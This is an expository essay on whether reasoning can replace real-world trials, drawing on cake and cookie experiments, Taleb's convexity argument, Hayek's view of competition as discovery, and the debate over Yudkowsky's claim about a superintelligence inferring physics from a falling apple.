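# Trial and error versus internal search as ways of finding good solutions

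## Two ways to find a good solution

A good solution can be found by trial and error or by internal search. In trial and error, a searcher tries one option after another in practice and keeps what works. In internal search, the searcher uses thought or computation to predict how the options would turn out, and acts only on the one that looks best. Scientists, engineers, firms and animals use a mixture of both, and writers on evolution, management and computing have long disagreed about how far internal search can replace trials.

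The disagreement affects how much intelligence helps. A clever searcher has a large advantage over a patient one if good reasoning can replace most real tests, but only a small one if tests rule out bad options using fewer resources than thought does. Some writers reject the contrast and hold that thinking is itself trial and error, run on a stored model of the world.

### Generating, evaluating and selecting

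Both methods generate candidates, or possible solutions of unknown quality, then evaluate them, keep the better ones, and usually repeat the process. In *Two Faces of Search*, the management scholars Knudsen and Levinthal (2007) call the first two steps alternative generation and alternative evaluation. The machine learning essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" only for a process that evaluates several candidates before returning the best. This definition excludes a thermostat, which corrects the temperature without comparing options, and the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, which computes the answer directly.

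The industrial textbook *Design of Experiments* describes a pilot-plant study of a boxed cake mix. The experimenters varied flour, shortening (fat) and egg powder, each at a low and a high level, which gave eight recipes. A panel tasted a cake from each, and the panel's average judgment became the score. A cook choosing among these recipes can bake all eight. Each baking is a real-world trial, in which the cook puts a candidate into effect and observes the result. The panel's score is the feedback, and selection is easy because the cook only has to pick the highest-scoring recipe.

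If she wants to bake fewer cakes, she needs an internal model, which is whatever a searcher uses to predict how a candidate would turn out. Csaszar (2015), who writes on business strategy, defines the mental kind as "a model of reality held in the mind of an individual", but an equation or a computer simulation can also serve as one. The simplest model for a cake assumes that the gains from increasing each ingredient add up. To use it, she bakes one cake with little of everything, then three more, each with a different ingredient increased. The table compares the sums, calculated from the textbook's scores, with the panel's actual judgments.

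| Flour | Shortening | Egg powder | Predicted by adding | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 50 g | 50 g | (baked first) | 3.52 |
| 400 g | 50 g | 50 g | (baked first) | 3.66 |
| 200 g | 100 g | 50 g | (baked first) | 4.74 |
| 200 g | 50 g | 100 g | (baked first) | 5.38 |
| 400 g | 100 g | 50 g | 4.88 | 5.20 |
| 400 g | 50 g | 100 g | 5.52 | 5.90 |
| 200 g | 100 g | 100 g | 6.60 | 4.36 |
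| 400 g | 100 g | 100 g | 6.74 | 4.86 |

The model predicts that the best cake uses a large amount of every ingredient. That cake scored 4.86, less than the 5.38 the cook had already reached in her first four cakes. The model ranks the best of the eight recipes only third. Extra shortening raises the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points when there is little egg powder but lowers it by about one point when there is a lot. The model cannot capture this interaction because it only adds up the separate effects of each ingredient. *Taguchi L8 (2 Level) Three Factor*, by the software vendor SigmaXL, describes a related cake experiment with the same problem, where an analyst who judged each ingredient separately would have set the butter at the wrong level.

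Baking all eight avoids the problem, but only because eight is a small number. Rocke (2025) points out in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* that the number of runs doubles with every factor, so five factors need 32. Ten would need 1,024, and twenty would need more than a million. Any search of realistic size therefore depends on pruning, which means removing candidates. A candidate can be removed because it did badly in a trial, or because someone reasoned that it would do badly and never tried it.

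### Where a candidate is evaluated, and how it arises

People often treat two questions about a search as one. The first is whether the searcher evaluates candidates in the world or on an internal model. The second is whether candidates arise by blind variation, meaning without any guide to which are likely to succeed, or with guidance.

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) uses a pile of rocks to isolate the question of where the search happens. Someone wants the rock closest in mass to a reference weight without going over. She can compare the rocks one by one on a balance, or she can weigh them all, type the masses into a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons there. Only the inputs to the procedure differ. The cook has the same choice. She can pick recipes by tossing coins or for a reason, and either way she can bake them or look up their predicted scores,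 which gives four combinations.

| | Candidates arise blindly | Candidates arise with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluated in the world** | Natural selection; an animal's first attempts at an unfamiliar problem | A planned experiment; an animal's later attempts, once past results steer them |
| **Evaluated on an internal model** | A computer simulation of randomly drawn designs | Pure planning; a simulation of designs that an engineer picked |

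Natural selection belongs at the top left because mutations arise whether or not they will help, and are then evaluated by survival. This blind variation is still constrained. Each new variant is a small change to a parent that lived long enough to reproduce, so the candidates cluster around what has already worked. Animal learning moves from left to right as experience builds up.

A computer simulation counts as internal search even if it takes thousands of runs, because nobody puts the simulated design into effect. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to control a robot inside a physics simulation, where practice runs use few resources. His chess program is similar, since it evaluates a great many moves internally for every one it plays.

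Science uses both internal search and real-world trials. Jerry Neumann, in *Trial and Error, Part 1*, quotes the philosopher John Dewey's 1910 account of inquiry, in which a person feels a difficulty, defines it, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out its implications, and only then turns to further observation and experiment. The reasoning step is internal search, and the experiment is a real-world trial. Neumann also quotes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who compared problem solving to exploring a maze and concluded that it "requires selective trial and error". Deciding which experiment is worth running also takes thought.

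*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google project that combined trial and error with internal search to improve chocolate chip cookies. In each of 144 trials, people baked a recipe, tasted it and scored it. A program used these scores to update a statistical model of how the score depended on the ingredients, then proposed the recipe with the largest expected improvement. The team had ruled out many possible recipes before baking any, because it took its range for each ingredient from existing recipes. Chefs at Google's Mountain View headquarters ruled out more, because the food service there insisted on the right to veto or edit the program's suggestions. They used this right mostly in the early rounds and later grew more confident in even the unusual recipes.

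The cook with the cake mix can also combine the methods. Her fifth cake, with a lot of all three ingredients, scored 4.86 when she expected 6.74. If she keeps to the model's list, she reaches the best recipe on the seventh baking. If she instead asks what went wrong, she may notice that the shortfall is far too large for flour to explain, since flour by itself had hardly mattered, and suspect that shortening and egg powder clash. She then tries a lot of flour and egg powder with little shortening. This sixth cake is the best recipe and scores 5.90, though she cannot be certain it is the best with two recipes still unbaked. Her guess also depended on the disappointing result of the fifth cake.

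Looking up a recipe in a spreadsheet uses no flour, and what it tells you may be wrong about the cake. Those are the differences between model and world that matter for counting trials. Some readers of Wentworth's essay doubted that the distinction is real, pointing out that spreadsheets and brains are physical too, so the difference is at most one of degree. They are right about the physics, but that doesn't change how trials should be counted.

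Small-scale tests are harder to classify. The Google team baked about 20 cookies per recipe in Pittsburgh. In Mountain View, the bakers made about 1,000 from dough refrigerated overnight, and the diners turned out to want less sugar and less cayenne pepper. A Pittsburgh batch was a real-world trial of those cookies with those tasters, but only a prediction of how the recipe would do in Mountain View. Kochanski and colleagues suspect that the Pittsburgh tests helped less than they had hoped.

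### What each method costs

A trial takes time and material. The bakers at Google scooped more than a hundred thousand cookies. *Design of Experiments* also describes a study of laser welding in which the investigator ran eleven experiments, found during the analysis that they were too few, and had to run eleven more. Trials can also do harm. The Mountain View chefs had their veto because the cookies were served among the ordinary lunch desserts, where a bad recipe would have reached people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The feedback from trials is also imprecise. When the cake-mix experimenters baked their standard recipe three times, the panel scored it 4.73, 4.61 and 4.68. That spread is almost as wide as the gap between the two lowest-scoring recipes in the table, so one tasting of each is not enough to distinguish them reliably.

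Internal search uses computation or a person's attention, and it inherits every error in the model. Demski observes that such a search can do only as well as its model allows, while its actual success depends on the true consequences. The errors can be large. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon recalls that the designers of early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, had only fragments of theory. Most of their systems began with serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were badly off. Golovin and colleagues (2017) claim in *Google Vizier* that any sufficiently complex system acts as a black box once it is easier to experiment with than to understand.

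When someone wrongly rules out an option just by thinking about it, the mistake is also hard to detect. If a chef rejects a recipe that diners would have loved, nobody finds out because the recipe is never made.

Building the model also takes work, often including trials of its own. Wentworth calls a model a capital investment, one that takes a lot of work to make but is worth it if many later questions can draw on it. The cake mix study supports his view. In the version that the software firm Umetrics presents in *Cake Mix*, the best-tasting cake would have raised production costs from 4.4 to 5.1 Swedish kronor, which the producer could not accept. The investigator went back to the model fitted to the same eleven cakes (the eight recipes plus three bakings of the standard one) and found a recipe that cost 4.2 kronor and scored 5.2 for taste, compared with 4.7 for the standard recipe. The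 goal had changed from the tastiest cake to a better cake for less money, but the investigator could still use the old data. Those data would not have helped with every question. Taste scores are useless for predicting shelf life, just as a spreadsheet of masses, as one of Wentworth's readers noted, is useless for finding the most beautiful rock.

A model can be useful without being accurate. In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) used computer simulations of searchers who had a much simplified picture of a complex problem, and found that even these crude pictures were a powerful guide at the start of a search. Whether a model is worth using depends above all on the resources each trial takes. Demski describes the two limits. If evaluating an option takes almost no resources, the searcher can check every option and doesn't need a clever method. As the resources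 required go to infinity, the searcher can't filter options by testing and has to commit to a single one and try to make it good. Baking cookies is near the first limit, while guiding a missile, which flies only one path, is near the second.

### The question in dispute

Raw intelligence here means skill and speed at internal search. It excludes data, equipment, experience and resources, although these also help people find good solutions, and people often credit the results to intelligence. For example, a cook who works out from five scores that shortening and egg powder clash is using raw intelligence, while one who remembers it from an earlier job is using experience. A cook with eight ovens can find a good recipe by testing many batches, without needing either.

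The separation is less clean for the internal model, because a model's quality depends on both its data and the thinking that went into it. From the same eleven scores, one analyst may add up single effects while another fits a term for each pair of ingredients, as the textbook's equation does. Only the second will see why the richest cake scores lower than expected. More thought can therefore improve a model without new trials, but nobody agrees on how far it can do so before more data are needed.

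Thinking also guides the choice of trials. *Searching in the Dark*, Malladi's mathematical study of discovery, treats the searcher as someone who repeatedly chooses what to try next and when to stop. Better reasoning can improve both choices, and so reduce the number of trials, even when it cannot predict any single result with confidence. For the cake mix, a little reasoning brought eight bakings down to six. A good enough theory of baking might bring them down to one, but relying on a poor theory would leave the cook with a worse cake than she already had. The dispute is over how far thinking more or better can reduce the number of real-world trials that a given problem needs.

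## The case for trial and error

Natural selection shows how much trial and error can achieve without thought. It has produced eyes, brains and livers through blind variation and survival alone. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, in *Infinite Stupidity* (2011), describes these organs as too complex for any of us to have designed.

### Improvement without foresight

Selection works because it keeps partial successes. If a design depends on twenty yes-or-no choices and works only when all of them are right, trying the 1,048,576 combinations one after another will take about half a million trials on average. But if each right choice brings a gain by itself, a searcher can change one choice at a time, keep whatever helps, and finish in about twenty trials. She doesn't need to know why any of the changes helped. Natural selection accumulates improvements in the same way, but more slowly, because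 it can spread them only at a limited rate.

Pagel thinks human ideas evolve in much the same way. People copy whatever seems to work for others, so social learning sorts ideas as natural selection sorts genes. *Homo erectus* made the same few tools for about 1.5 million years, whereas modern humans pick the best version they can see and build on it. But copying can only sort ideas that somebody has already had. Pagel doubts the common assumption that inventors know roughly where they are heading, since few of us could say in advance what would make a spear fly better or an arrowhead penetrate deeper. He suggests that the mind may produce ideas almost at random, and that random attempts may even be the best strategy when nobody knows what the possibilities are like.

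He offers this as a conjecture, and his main evidence is the reader's own sense of not knowing how to improve a spear. Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied in *[Link] There is nothing like “intelligence”, only an evolution is going on* that nobody designs a computer by randomly rearranging the transistors of the last one, or writes software by altering random lines of code, and that neither method would work in any feasible time. The example of the twenty choices suggests why. Most random changes to a program break it, so there are few partial gains to keep. One programmer in the discussion described working from models on a whiteboard, adapting known solutions and only rarely finding something new, but allowed that those rare ideas might have a more or less random origin.

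Another commenter defended Pagel by citing a program that packs circles into the smallest possible square. It starts with no knowledge of packing except that circles must not overlap, and it improves its arrangements by mutation and selection. According to this commenter, it holds many records against human experts and their software. That is good evidence for blind variation, at least in problems where better methods no longer make progress. But it doesn't support real-world trials, because the computer evaluates every arrangement internally, using an exact model of circles in a square. Much of the trial and error in Pagel's account is also internal, since he supposes that the subconscious tests a great many ideas before any reaches awareness.

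### The option to discard bad results

An argument that does not depend on where ideas come from is that of Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is an essayist who spent most of his adult life trading financial options, which give their holder the right to make a trade without the duty to do so. He finds the same arrangement in the kitchen. Someone adds a spice to hummus and tastes it, then keeps the addition if the hummus is better and drops it if not. If x is the change in quality that the spice brings, the cook's payoff is

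F(x) = max(x, 0),

which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The average of F(x) is therefore at least as large as F of the average x, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Taleb calls the difference between the two the convexity bias. Suppose the spice is equally likely to improve the dish by 1 or to spoil it by 1. The average change is 0, and F(0) is also 0, but the cook gains 1 half the time and loses nothing the other half, so her average payoff is 0.5. With a stronger spice, equally likely to bring +2 or −2, the average change is still 0, but her average payoff rises to 1. The extra uncertainty helps her because she gains more when the spice works and still loses nothing when it doesn't.

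Choosing more often also improves the result. Taleb claims that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option, and the same example supports this. If each year brings +1 or −1, someone who can discard every bad year gains 2.5 on average over the five years. Someone who must accept or reject the five-year total gains only 0.94, because the bad years cancel most of the good ones. Taleb concludes that plans should be short and offer frequent chances to stop.

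In *Trial With Small Error* (2013), a talk at Stanford, Taleb also described a computer simulation he ran to compare this freedom with knowledge. One person is very intelligent and knows where he is going, but has no convexity in his payoff. The other is a tinkerer who has convexity but no idea where he is going, and he does far better. Taleb does not state how large an advantage he gave the first person or how widely the tinkerer's results varied, and the outcome depends on both. The table uses the hummus example again, with the assumption that knowledge improves every result by 0.3.

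| Possible changes | Average if the cook must keep every result | Average if she may discard bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, no knowledge | 0 | 0.5 |
| +2 or −2, no knowledge | 0 | 1 |
| +1.3 or −0.7, with knowledge | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| +2.3 or −1.7, with knowledge | 0.3 | 1.15 |

The simulation compares a knowledgeable cook who must keep every result (0.3 here) with an ignorant cook who may discard results (0.5 or 1). It shows that the freedom to discard can be worth more than moderate knowledge when results vary a lot. Knowledge still helps a cook who has that freedom, and the cook with both has the highest averages in the table. But her knowledge adds only 0.15, because half the time it improves a dish she throws away, and it adds no more when the variation doubles. Taleb compares a rigid business plan to a highway without exits. People with a theory may well be prone to such plans, but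 a chef who understands flavour can throw away a bad batch like anyone else.

She would gain more from knowing in advance which spices would fail. She would then add only the good ones, averaging 0.5 per spice considered in the ±1 case without spoiling any hummus. Internal search can also provide the option if the internal model is accurate. Taleb's case for real-world trials therefore also depends on his claim that such foresight is rare in what he calls opaque fields, where people can see little of the chain from cause to effect. Cooking is his extreme case, as nobody has managed to design a dish from chemical equations. He considers medicine and engineering mostly opaque too, citing Gerhard Domagk's search for antimicrobial drugs among hundreds of dyes, but he makes an exception for physics.

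### Cheap errors and many small bets

Trial and error works only when errors cause small losses. With changes of ±1 the option is worth 0.5 per trial, so a cook whose ingredients cost the equivalent of 0.6 loses by experimenting. Taleb writes that trial and error "cannot be unconditionally effective", since errors also crash planes and bring down buildings. In the Stanford talk, Taleb called "trial and error" a misnomer and proposed "trial with small error" instead.

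An error that ends the search is worse than a large loss, because it prevents all later trials. Someone who runs a 1 per cent risk of ruin at each trial has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred trials. Commoncog's *The Superiority of 'Trial & Error'*, which recommends Taleb's approach to businesspeople, therefore rules out any bet that could ruin the person making it. Natural selection can continue after fatal errors because a lineage has other members. Taleb's statement that mutations come at no cost is therefore roughly true of the lineage, though a harmful mutation may kill the animal that has it. An aircraft designer cannot risk passengers' lives in this way, so she has to begin with simulations or tests of single parts, and she depends on how well these predict a full flight.

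When trials are cheap, Taleb's "1/N" rule is to run as many as possible and divide the budget equally among them. His reason is that returns from research are very uneven. One trial in a thousand may bring half of the total gains, and nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. Farnam Street's *Seven Rules of Anti-Fragility* puts the advice a little more cautiously, calling the strategy "almost always best" when payoffs are convex.

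The rule applies when a discovery is worth the same regardless of what the trial cost. Penicillin, for example, would have been as valuable from a cheap experiment as from an expensive one. When the return is proportional to the stake, as with shares, spreading the money reduces the risk but doesn't change the average return. Each trial also has to be big enough to distinguish good candidates from bad ones. If the budget is split among too many trials, the searcher will discard good candidates too.

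Critics have compared the strategy to buying lottery tickets. Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012) argues that Taleb never identifies what makes a risky opportunity attractive, so his readers have to find good ones by random sampling, and investors who sample risky bets at random do badly. Taleb replies that lotteries are artificial, with overpriced tickets and a capped prize, whereas research has no known upper limit on what it can yield. That is a fair distinction, but a convex bet can still cost more than it is worth, and the searcher needs some estimate of its worth to avoid overpaying. Commoncog describes a graduate of an elite American university who launched one startup after another in Singapore without the skills to run any of them. He might have gained more from learning those skills before starting the next one.

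### How many trials knowledge is worth

A standard statistical model gives a rough rate of exchange between knowledge and trials. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. A searcher tries n candidates and keeps the best. The expected quality of that best candidate is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

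where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the chance that a candidate falls below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The formula is a special case of one that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. It covers every way in which one candidate can have quality x while the other n − 1 are worse.

If the quality of candidates is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, as the table *Expected values of normal order statistics* records. The best of a hundred is on average 2.51 above it, which is half the average gap between best and worst in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. In this setting, knowledge that raises a searcher's average candidate by one standard deviation helps about as much as ten times as many trials, because it raises her expected best of ten from 1.54 to 2.54,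 close to what a searcher without that knowledge gets from a hundred.

Whether that favours trials depends on how practical they are to run. Someone making hummus could taste ninety extra batches, but an engineer couldn't build ninety extra bridges. The ignorant searcher also needs proportionally more trials to keep up as the knowledgeable searcher runs more. According to an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), he would need about 2,600 trials to match a knowledgeable searcher who runs a hundred.

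Knowledge can lose this advantage if it makes candidates too much alike. Suppose an expert's proposals are one standard deviation better on average than an uninformed searcher's but vary only half as much, because she sticks to what her theory recommends. With ten trials each, her best proposal is still expected to be better, at 1.77 standard deviations above the uninformed average compared with 1.54 for the searcher's best. The two are equal at about 27 trials, and with a hundred the searcher is ahead, by 2.51 to 2.25. This is perhaps the best argument for trial and error in the bell-curve case, because a large number of uninformed attempts can beat the same number of informed ones.

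Very unequal payoffs shift the balance much further toward trial and error. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worth 1,000 and every other is worth 1. The rare winner then accounts for about half of the total, as in Taleb's figure for research.

| Trials | Expected best, bell curve | Chance of finding the rare winner | Expected best, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% | 11 |
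| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% | 633 |

If payoffs follow a bell curve, going from ten trials to a hundred raises the expected best result by about one standard deviation. If payoffs are so unequal that one candidate holds nearly all the value, the same increase makes the expected best almost nine times as large, because a short search will probably miss that candidate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Taleb's earlier *The Black Swan* gives the example of shares in drug companies, where an investor can lose only the stake but a blockbuster drug can multiply it many times.

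Knowledge that makes each ordinary candidate slightly better hardly matters in such a search. Knowledge that doubles the chance of drawing the winner is equivalent to about twice as many trials, and a patient searcher without it can run the extra trials. Only someone who could pick out the winner, or narrow the field to a handful of candidates, would save most of the thousand trials. Unequal payoffs therefore favour trial and error when nobody can recognise the winner in advance, but they also make the ability to recognise it extremely valuable.

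### Competition as a discovery procedure

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that nobody can recognise the winners in a whole economy in advance. His *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Holding a sporting contest would be absurd if everyone knew who would win. Similarly, competition would be a wasteful way to arrange production if somebody already knew which goods people wanted and who could make them most cheaply.

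The facts he had in mind are local and often short-lived, and the people who hold them may be unable to report them. Much of a trader's knowledge is the ability to notice an opportunity once prices show that it is worth looking for one. This objection to internal search is separate from the objection that the calculation is too difficult. No planner, however intelligent, would have the data for a good internal model, because some of the data exist only once people compete.

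Hayek had worked out part of this view in a dispute with socialist economists who also believed in trial and error. The dispute began with the size of the planning problem. Vilfredo Pareto had calculated that an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would require solving 70,699 equations, and concluded that the only practical way to solve them was to watch what the market did. In his 1928 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Fred Taylor proposed a way to avoid solving the equations. Under his proposal, as *Taylor, Fred Manville (1855–1932)* (Fusfeld, 1987) describes it, a socialist state would set prices for the factors of production and correct them by trial and error until supply matched demand. Oskar Lange developed the scheme in the 1930s. Planners could start from arbitrary prices, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded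 demand. Each round of prices is a real-world trial, and the shortages and surpluses are the feedback.

The economist Don Lavoie, quoted by Econlib (2012), complained that Taylor spent two-thirds of his address assuming that the authorities already knew the right values and fewer than five pages on how they would find them. Hayek (1940), in *Individualism and Economic Order*, granted that planners could approach the right prices by trial and error if conditions stayed constant. But conditions change daily, and a board that has to collect reports, check them and publish new price lists will always lag behind buyers and sellers who can act at once. It would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, which hides differences of time, place and quality. Customers order ships, buildings and much machinery one by one, so there is hardly a standard product to price.

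Hayek's other objection is that a board that fixes prices limits who may run a trial. He points out that somebody has to discover the cheapest way to make something, sometimes almost from day to day, though economists often write as if firms already knew it. The discoverer is often an outsider. In a market, the outsider can back the idea with his own money and undercut the established firms. Under the board, the outsider has to persuade its members first, and until then "the new idea cannot be proved by experiment". Taylor and Lange let planners experiment with prices, whereas competition also lets anyone experiment with products and methods. Many people can do so at once, and those who try bear most of the losses.

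Almost thirty years after his original essay, Lange wrote that his answer would now be simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now regarded the market as an old-fashioned calculating device, slow and prone to fluctuations, and preferred internal search to the trials he had once recommended. He still conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm forecasts about consumer goods. A faster computer answers Pareto's difficulty. It does less against Hayek's objection about methods, because nobody can enter a production method into the equations until someone has thought of it.

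The argument that competition finds things out better than planning is stronger than the evidence for it. Hayek admits that nobody can measure how well competition discovers unknown facts, since they would already have to know those facts. People can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he thinks history emphatically shows that they do. But those societies differ in many other ways, and no country ever adopted Lange's scheme. Hayek acknowledges that competition has a considerable cost, but he wants people to compare it with alternatives they could actually use, not with a planner who knows everything.

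### Whether practice came before theory

Taleb also draws on history, where he thinks practitioners more often found what worked first and theorists explained it afterwards. Textbooks tend to present technology as applied science instead, which he compares to lecturing birds on how to fly. He claims there is very little evidence that fundamental research contributed much to the industrial revolution compared with the tinkering of hobbyists, and refers readers to Terence Kealey's *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* and Joel Mokyr's *The Gifts of Athena*.

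Even if he is right about the order of events, it doesn't follow that trial and error is the better method, because histories of invention mostly record the attempts that succeeded. Suppose that 10,000 tinkerers each have one chance in 1,000 of inventing something useful, while 100 theorists each have one chance in 50. On average, the tinkerers will produce ten inventions and the theorists two. A historian who counts inventions will credit tinkering with most of them, although each theorist was twenty times as likely to succeed. A defender of tinkering can answer that society cares about inventions per pound spent, and that if training and equipping a theorist costs as much as a hundred tinkerers, the tinkerers are the better investment. That may be true, but a list of successes is not enough to establish it.

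The same problem affects the reputation of great thinkers. Pagel observes that if everyone has a tiny chance of being the next Einstein, then among a billion people somebody will be, and that person will look like a genius whether or not he reasoned better than anybody else. Such luck makes it hard to judge either method by its famous practitioners.

One of Taleb's own examples also weakens his case. He notes that at least five thousand years passed between the invention of the wheel and the idea of putting wheels on a suitcase, and he blames a taste for complicated solutions. Testing a wheeled suitcase would have been cheap and safe, and would have made the benefit obvious, but nobody did it because nobody had proposed it. Cheap trials are therefore of little use until someone thinks of the right thing to try.

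To compare tinkering with theory fairly, a historian would need to know how many people tried each, what they spent and how often they failed. Most failed tinkerers left no record of their work. Taleb recommends cataloguing negative results and paying researchers for them, so that later searchers don't repeat the same mistakes. The catalogue would also provide some of the missing failure counts.

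## The case that reasoning can replace trials

A record of past failures helps only someone who can work out what those failures imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, thinks people learn very little from the observations they already have. He believes a better reasoner would need far fewer observations, and so could skip many trials.

### Getting more from the same data

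Yudkowsky made the argument in a science fiction story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second. Each change carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when astronomers have recorded 4,194,304 changes. Nobody can experiment on whoever is sending the signal, so people can only think about it.

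They notice that the signal nearly repeats itself every 32 changes, and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid. After years of work, they have two main theories: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years after the first signal, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 changes, about two minutes' worth, fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and contradict the leading automaton theories. Physicists then guess at the laws of motion. They make major revisions after the third grid, learn little from the fourth, and find that the next few look almost exactly as expected.

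Yudkowsky concludes that even these people waste most of their data. He accepts that what anyone can learn from an observation is limited, since one more bit will on average remove at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. But twenty bits, used perfectly, could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and the first grid contains far more than twenty bits even after allowing for its repetitions. His standard of perfect use is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, favours the simpler ones and updates on the data. Nobody could carry it out, because it needs infinite computing power, so Yudkowsky uses it only to show how much room there is above human performance.

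New data still matter in the story. From time to time somebody shows a group of brilliant students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows, to see how well their theories predict the rest. This tests a theory without any new observation, because the students cannot have fitted it to rows they have never seen. Yet such students arrive at both of the leading theories, and nobody can tell from the old data which is right. Two minutes of the second grid are enough to choose between them, because thinking had already reduced a vast number of possible explanations to two. It is uncertain whether thought would get as far outside fiction, since Yudkowsky chose how readable the message would be.

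### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story's boldest claim, Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner far beyond any human that watches the world through a webcam and revises its beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, "as a hypothesis". It would be considering the theory even if it still preferred Newton's. He adds that it might think of general relativity after one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

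A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Three frames are enough to show that the apple accelerates, but many theories predict this. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation is harder to believe on the same evidence because it requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away.

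Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's law of gravity, because they don't visibly pull on each other. By his law, two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal argues that observations that separate one cause from all the others rarely happen by accident. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. One of the main differences is in the orbit of Mercury, and it is about a hundredth of a degree per century.

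titotal also gave readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass to study, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so anyone who confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

The spaceship alternative resembles the idea Einstein started from, his equivalence principle, which holds that a person in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. A reasoner that saw how well the spaceship explains the apple would already have one of the ideas behind general relativity, which gives Yudkowsky's wording some support. But the frames would give it no reason to prefer the full theory to many simpler ones. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible, and fairly weak, if it means only that the theory would occur to such a reasoner. Bernhard Riemann invented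 the theory's geometry before Einstein had a use for it. The claim is wrong if it means that three frames would make general relativity probable, which is roughly how titotal took it.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects to the idea of a brilliant reasoner that knows nothing. What anyone can learn from a picture of an apple depends on what they already know about light, movement and planets. That knowledge has to come from earlier data or from whoever designed the reasoner. Neither critic denies that better reasoners learn faster. titotal thinks a machine given the same experimental results could have reached the known laws of physics much sooner than people did, but could not have reached them without the experiments.

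### Good rules without practice

Thane Ruthenis makes a more general argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023). Suppose someone wants a good rule of action, such as "open in the centre" at noughts and crosses. Whether the rule is good depends on how the environment works and on what the person wants. If E is the structure of the environment, G the goal and h the best rule, then

h = f(E, G).

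This formula determines h from E and G alone, without the results of past attempts. Those results can help only by revealing E, so someone who already knows E learns nothing more about h from them.

Ruthenis imagines a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses and hears the rules again. Without playing practice games, even in her head, she will see almost at once that the centre is a good opening because it keeps the most options open. Four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three for a corner and two for the middle of an edge. Similarly, a mathematician who learns a new theorem fits it into what she knows and sees where it leads, rather than writing down random strings of symbols to see which apply it correctly.

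The centre may not be the best opening, however, as Ruthenis acknowledges. If both sides play perfectly the game is always a draw, so the openings differ only in how easily an opponent can go wrong. Four of the opponent's eight replies to a centre opening lose against correct play, compared with seven of the eight replies to a corner opening. A player has to work through the replies to see this. The corner is also no better against an opponent who always gives the one safe reply, and she can't work out from the rules whether her opponent will do that, so she would have to play him to find out.

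E includes an opponent's habits, customers' tastes and a drug's side effects. Outside games and mathematics, people seldom know E in advance. Ruthenis concedes that in practice people have to infer the rules from how things tend to turn out, and that practical experience is often the most efficient way to learn them. He can still claim that a trial is valuable only for what it reveals about E. That is correct if computation is unlimited, but learning E may still take a great many trials.

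Knowing E can still leave a lot of computation to do. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, so no more data is needed. But twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion round trips, and a computer checking a billion each second would take almost two years. The essay concludes that data can imply an answer that nobody can compute in practice. That is true of some problems, but better reasoning can also reduce the work. A method that builds long routes out of the best shorter ones handles twenty cities in about 400 million steps, which would take the same computer less than a second. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, though in the worst cases the work for every known exact method still grows very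 rapidly as cities are added.

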